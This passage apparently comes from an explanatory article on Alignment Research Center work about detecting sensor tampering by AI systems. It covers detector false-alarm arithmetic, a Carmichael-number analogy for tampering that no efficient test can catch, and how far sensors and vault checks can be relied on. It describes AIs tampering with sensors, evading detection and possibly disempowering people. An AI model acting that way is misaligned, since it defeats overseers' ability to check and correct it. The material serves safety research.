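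Even a score of 0.94 could mean mostly false alarms in practice. A detector of about that quality might catch 70% of tampering while wrongly flagging 5% of honest plans. If one plan in 1,000 involves tampering, then among 100,000 plans it would catch 70 of the 100 tampering plans and flag 4,995 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 72 would be real. Johnston and colleagues think the method may suit low-stakes uses but needs to improve before anyone relies on it where a failure would be serious.

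### Fakes that pass every efficient test

Detectors may improve, but there may also be tampering that no efficient test of the predictor can distinguish from a genuine result. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with prime numbers.

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. You pick a smaller number a, raise it to the power n, and divide the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For n = 7 and a = 3, for example, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 is not prime.

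A few numbers that aren't prime pass for every choice of a. These are the Carmichael numbers, and the smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. This means a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore also when divided by 561.

In the analogy, passing the test is like a camera showing happy people. Prime numbers are the cases where the people really are happy, and Carmichael numbers are the cases where somebody has tampered with the camera.

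Carmichael numbers are rare. There are only 43 below one million, compared with 78,498 primes, so a random number in that range that always passes the test is almost certainly prime. The danger comes from searching for a number that also has some other property. If someone asks for a number above 17 that always passes the test and is divisible by 17, no prime qualifies, and the search returns 561, a Carmichael number. If the property were less obvious, they might not notice that it ruled out the primes. A search for plans that look good against increasingly capable thieves could likewise rule out most honest plans.

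The Rabin–Miller test can show that 561 is not prime. When 2¹⁴⁰ is divided by 561, the remainder is 67, and 67² is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, the only numbers below it whose squares leave a remainder of 1 would be 1 and 560. The test looks for exceptions like 67. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before they had a better one, and an AI's training might similarly produce a good way of predicting footage without producing any way of telling why the footage looks good.

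This would defeat most of the methods above that rely on the AI's knowledge. If no efficient procedure exists for working out the answer, rewarding honest answers can't produce a truthful reporter, and understanding the predictor's internals doesn't help. In some sense such an AI wouldn't know whether the diamond was there, so it would be odd to call it a liar, but its plans could still disempower people.

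The Alignment Research Center knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient test separates them. Primes and Carmichael numbers come closest, but good tests can tell them apart. Even so, the center estimates only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would cover so many kinds of computation that failing to find exceptions is weak evidence for it.

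### How far to rely on sensors

If no test of the predictor works, people can still check the world. For example, the owner can open the vault without understanding any of the AI's reasoning. The same Alignment Research Center post gives reasons both for and against relying on such checks.

It is hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. That is encouraging, but the comparison with AIs is imperfect, because human rebels have to recruit people who may talk, and they can't copy themselves. AIs also leave traces, as the agents at OpenAI did, but staff saw several of those traces weeks before they understood them.

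Sensors that couldn't withstand a determined attack on their own might still be strong enough that an AI would almost never fool them by accident, even with a generally competent plan. Any plan that did fool them would then have to come from something that was trying to, and people might be able to detect that aim even if they couldn't detect the tampering in the predicted footage. The Alignment Research Center considers this possible but hasn't shown that it works, because whatever proposes the plans might also be unable to tell tampering from honest work.

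The main worry is a world in which the most capable AIs would tamper if they could, and only the defenders' greater physical strength stops them. The post calls such a world "highly unstable and vulnerable to mistaken assumptions or external shocks". A war could destroy the sensors, or an assumption about what AIs can't do could turn out to be wrong.

These views conflict less if sensors only have to work for a limited time. With a 2% chance each year that the balance tips towards the AIs, people have a 90% chance of getting through five years safely but only a 36% chance of getting through fifty. That risk might be acceptable while people learn to build AIs that wouldn't tamper even if they could, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement. The Alignment Research Center thinks people may be able to manage these problems for a long time, perhaps even with AIs well beyond human ability.
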